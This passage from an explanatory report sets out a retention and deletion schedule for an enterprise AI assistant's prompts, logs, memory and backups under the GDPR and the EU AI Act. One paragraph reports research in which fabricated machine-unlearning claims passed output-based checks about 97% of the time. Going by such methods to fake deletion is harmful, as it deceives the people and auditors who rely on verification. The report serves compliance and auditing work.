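The EDPB recommends that organisations verify deletion and be able to demonstrate it. The firm could test deletion with an invented supplier. An employee would mention the supplier in a chat, upload a file about it, have the assistant save it to memory and then delete everything. Technicians would search each store for the name and ask the assistant about it in several ways. They would need to repeat the test after rebuilding the search index or restoring a backup, since either can bring deleted data back.

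Xu and colleagues propose reporting how much of the system such tests cover. Suppose the firm tests six of the eight kinds of places where a prompt can leave copies, and finds the supplier in one. It has tested 75% of the places and passed in 62.5%. The remaining two might be the provider's caches and backups, which the firm can't inspect. Reporting both percentages stops the firm from presenting an untested store as clean. But they aren't probabilities that the data is gone, and the firm could change them just by dividing the places differently.

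Checking that data has been removed from a trained model is harder because whoever runs the model controls its answers. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, created false deletion claims that passed output-based checks about 97% of the time. Their own check, which compares the model's internal activity before and after the supposed removal, rejected more than 99% of them. Customers of a closed model can't see that activity, so they would have to rely on the provider or an auditor.

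### Laws that pull in both directions

The GDPR pushes firms towards deletion. It limits how long they can store personal data and gives people a right to erasure on six grounds, including that the firm no longer needs their data or processed it unlawfully. If a former employee asks for erasure, the firm has to consider prompts that other people wrote about her as well as her own.

There are five exceptions, including when an organisation has a legal duty to keep the data or needs it for legal claims. The EDPB found that some organisations treated exceptions as automatic instead of checking each case. Violating these rights can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

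By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires logs to be created and kept for systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace how it worked. According to its *Article 26* page, deployers, the organisations that use the system, must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data".

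These duties don't apply yet. According to National Law Review, those for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as systems used in employment or credit assessment, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law to 2 August 2028. A system in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

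An assistant that finds contract changes in the purchasing manager's mail probably isn't high-risk, but using it to rank job applicants probably would be. The firm could then keep logs for longer in recruitment alone. The whole firm would send five million prompts in six months, but if recruiters sent 1% of them, the longer period would apply to only 50,000.

datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on a German data-protection blog, points out that the GDPR's test of necessity is hard to put into numbers, so the six-month minimum at least gives firms a baseline. It doesn't settle what a log has to contain. Article 12 speaks of events, so an event log with no prompt text may be enough for some systems. For one that ranks applicants, an investigator might need the text to see why the system rejected somebody.

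Security advice, such as David C's on logging full inputs and outputs, also favours keeping more data. The EDPB's report doesn't say how many days to keep AI prompts, so each firm has to justify its own choice.

Courts and regulators can suspend the normal schedule, even when people have a legal right to have their data erased, as the 2025 order against OpenAI showed. The amended AI Act also lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, order operators under its supervision to keep whatever it needs to check their compliance.

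Companies can prepare for such orders. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan advise companies to list all their AI data in advance and build controls that can pause deletion for one user, region or product. They also recommend recording the volume, cost and privacy effects of a hold, because these figures give a company a better chance of getting the hold narrowed or ended.

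Suppose the packaging supplier sues the example firm. If three employees dealt with the supplier, the firm could copy their last 30 working days of prompts, 1,800 in total, to a separate store that only its lawyers can open. Everyone else's prompts would expire as usual. If the firm could only switch deletion on or off for everyone, it would have to preserve all 1.2 million prompts.

### A schedule for the example firm

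The schedule below is one reasonable set of choices. Its periods are proposals with no legal status, except for the six-month minimum for high-risk uses.

| Record | Period | Purpose | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history (questions and answers) | 90 days, or until the employee deletes it | Returning to earlier work | The employee |
| Full log (prompts with excerpts, tool results, answers) | 30 days, with no backup | Repairing faults and investigating attacks | Three named security staff, who record a reason each time |
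| Event log (user, time, item numbers, tools, provider) | 12 months | Tracing an intrusion and warning those affected | Security staff and auditors |
| Uploaded files | 7 days after last use | Answering questions about the file | The employee who uploaded it |
| Assistant memory and its summaries | Until the employee deletes them, or 6 months without use | Saving employees from repeating themselves | The employee |
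| Search index | As long as the original, with deletions carried out within a day | Retrieval | Search software, after a permission check |
| Filter alarms | Text for 30 days or until an investigation ends, verdicts for 12 months | Investigating attacks and counting false alarms | Security staff |
| Backups | 30 days | Recovery after a failure or ransomware | Two administrators, only to restore data |
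| Deletion register (item numbers only) | 12 months | Repeating deletions after a restore and proving them | Administrators and the privacy officer |
| Provider's copy | None where ZDR is available, otherwise 30 days | Detecting misuse | The provider's approved reviewers, if flagged |
| Logs of high-risk uses | At least 6 months from December 2027 | Meeting the AI Act's logging duty | Staff who oversee the system, and regulators |
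| Data under legal hold | Until the hold ends, with a review every three months | Evidence | The firm's lawyers |
| Data for training | None | No approved purpose | Nobody |

The full log is the most disputed entry. A firm that worries mainly about theft could keep it for seven days and rely on the event log after that. But if the firm discovered the stranger's attack ten days later, it would know which messages the assistant had opened but would no longer have the prompt showing how the attack worked. As a compromise, it could keep only the prompts that set off an alarm for longer than seven days, though it would still lose the prompts from attacks that the filter missed.

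Chat history may matter more than the log because it lasts longer. Over 90 calendar days it would contain about 2.5 million questions and answers. An intruder who reached the chat server would get all of them, even if the firm deleted its logs quickly. Cutting the retention period to 30 days would remove two thirds of them but annoy employees who reuse old answers. Letting employees delete their own chats also reduces exposure, but it lets a dishonest employee remove evidence, at least after the full log has expired.

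Security staff would probably defend the 12-month event log by pointing out how late organizations discover intrusions. The agency that runs Australia's Medicare portal learned of its breach 83 days after it happened. Employees might reply that a year's record of when each person used the assistant, and which files it opened for them, lets the firm monitor them. Limiting who can read the log only partly answers that objection, since the firm can later change who has access.

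Regulators haven't settled how long backups may keep deleted data. The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", and the EDPB says it may issue guidance on what this means for backups. Without that guidance, the firm can't be sure that waiting 30 days for old backups to expire is fast enough.

Retention of the provider's copy depends on whether providers need stored text to detect misuse, which is disputed, and on whether the firm's preferred model is available with zero data retention (ZDR). The firm might accept 30-day retention for the few tasks that need the most capable model and send everything else to a model with no storage.
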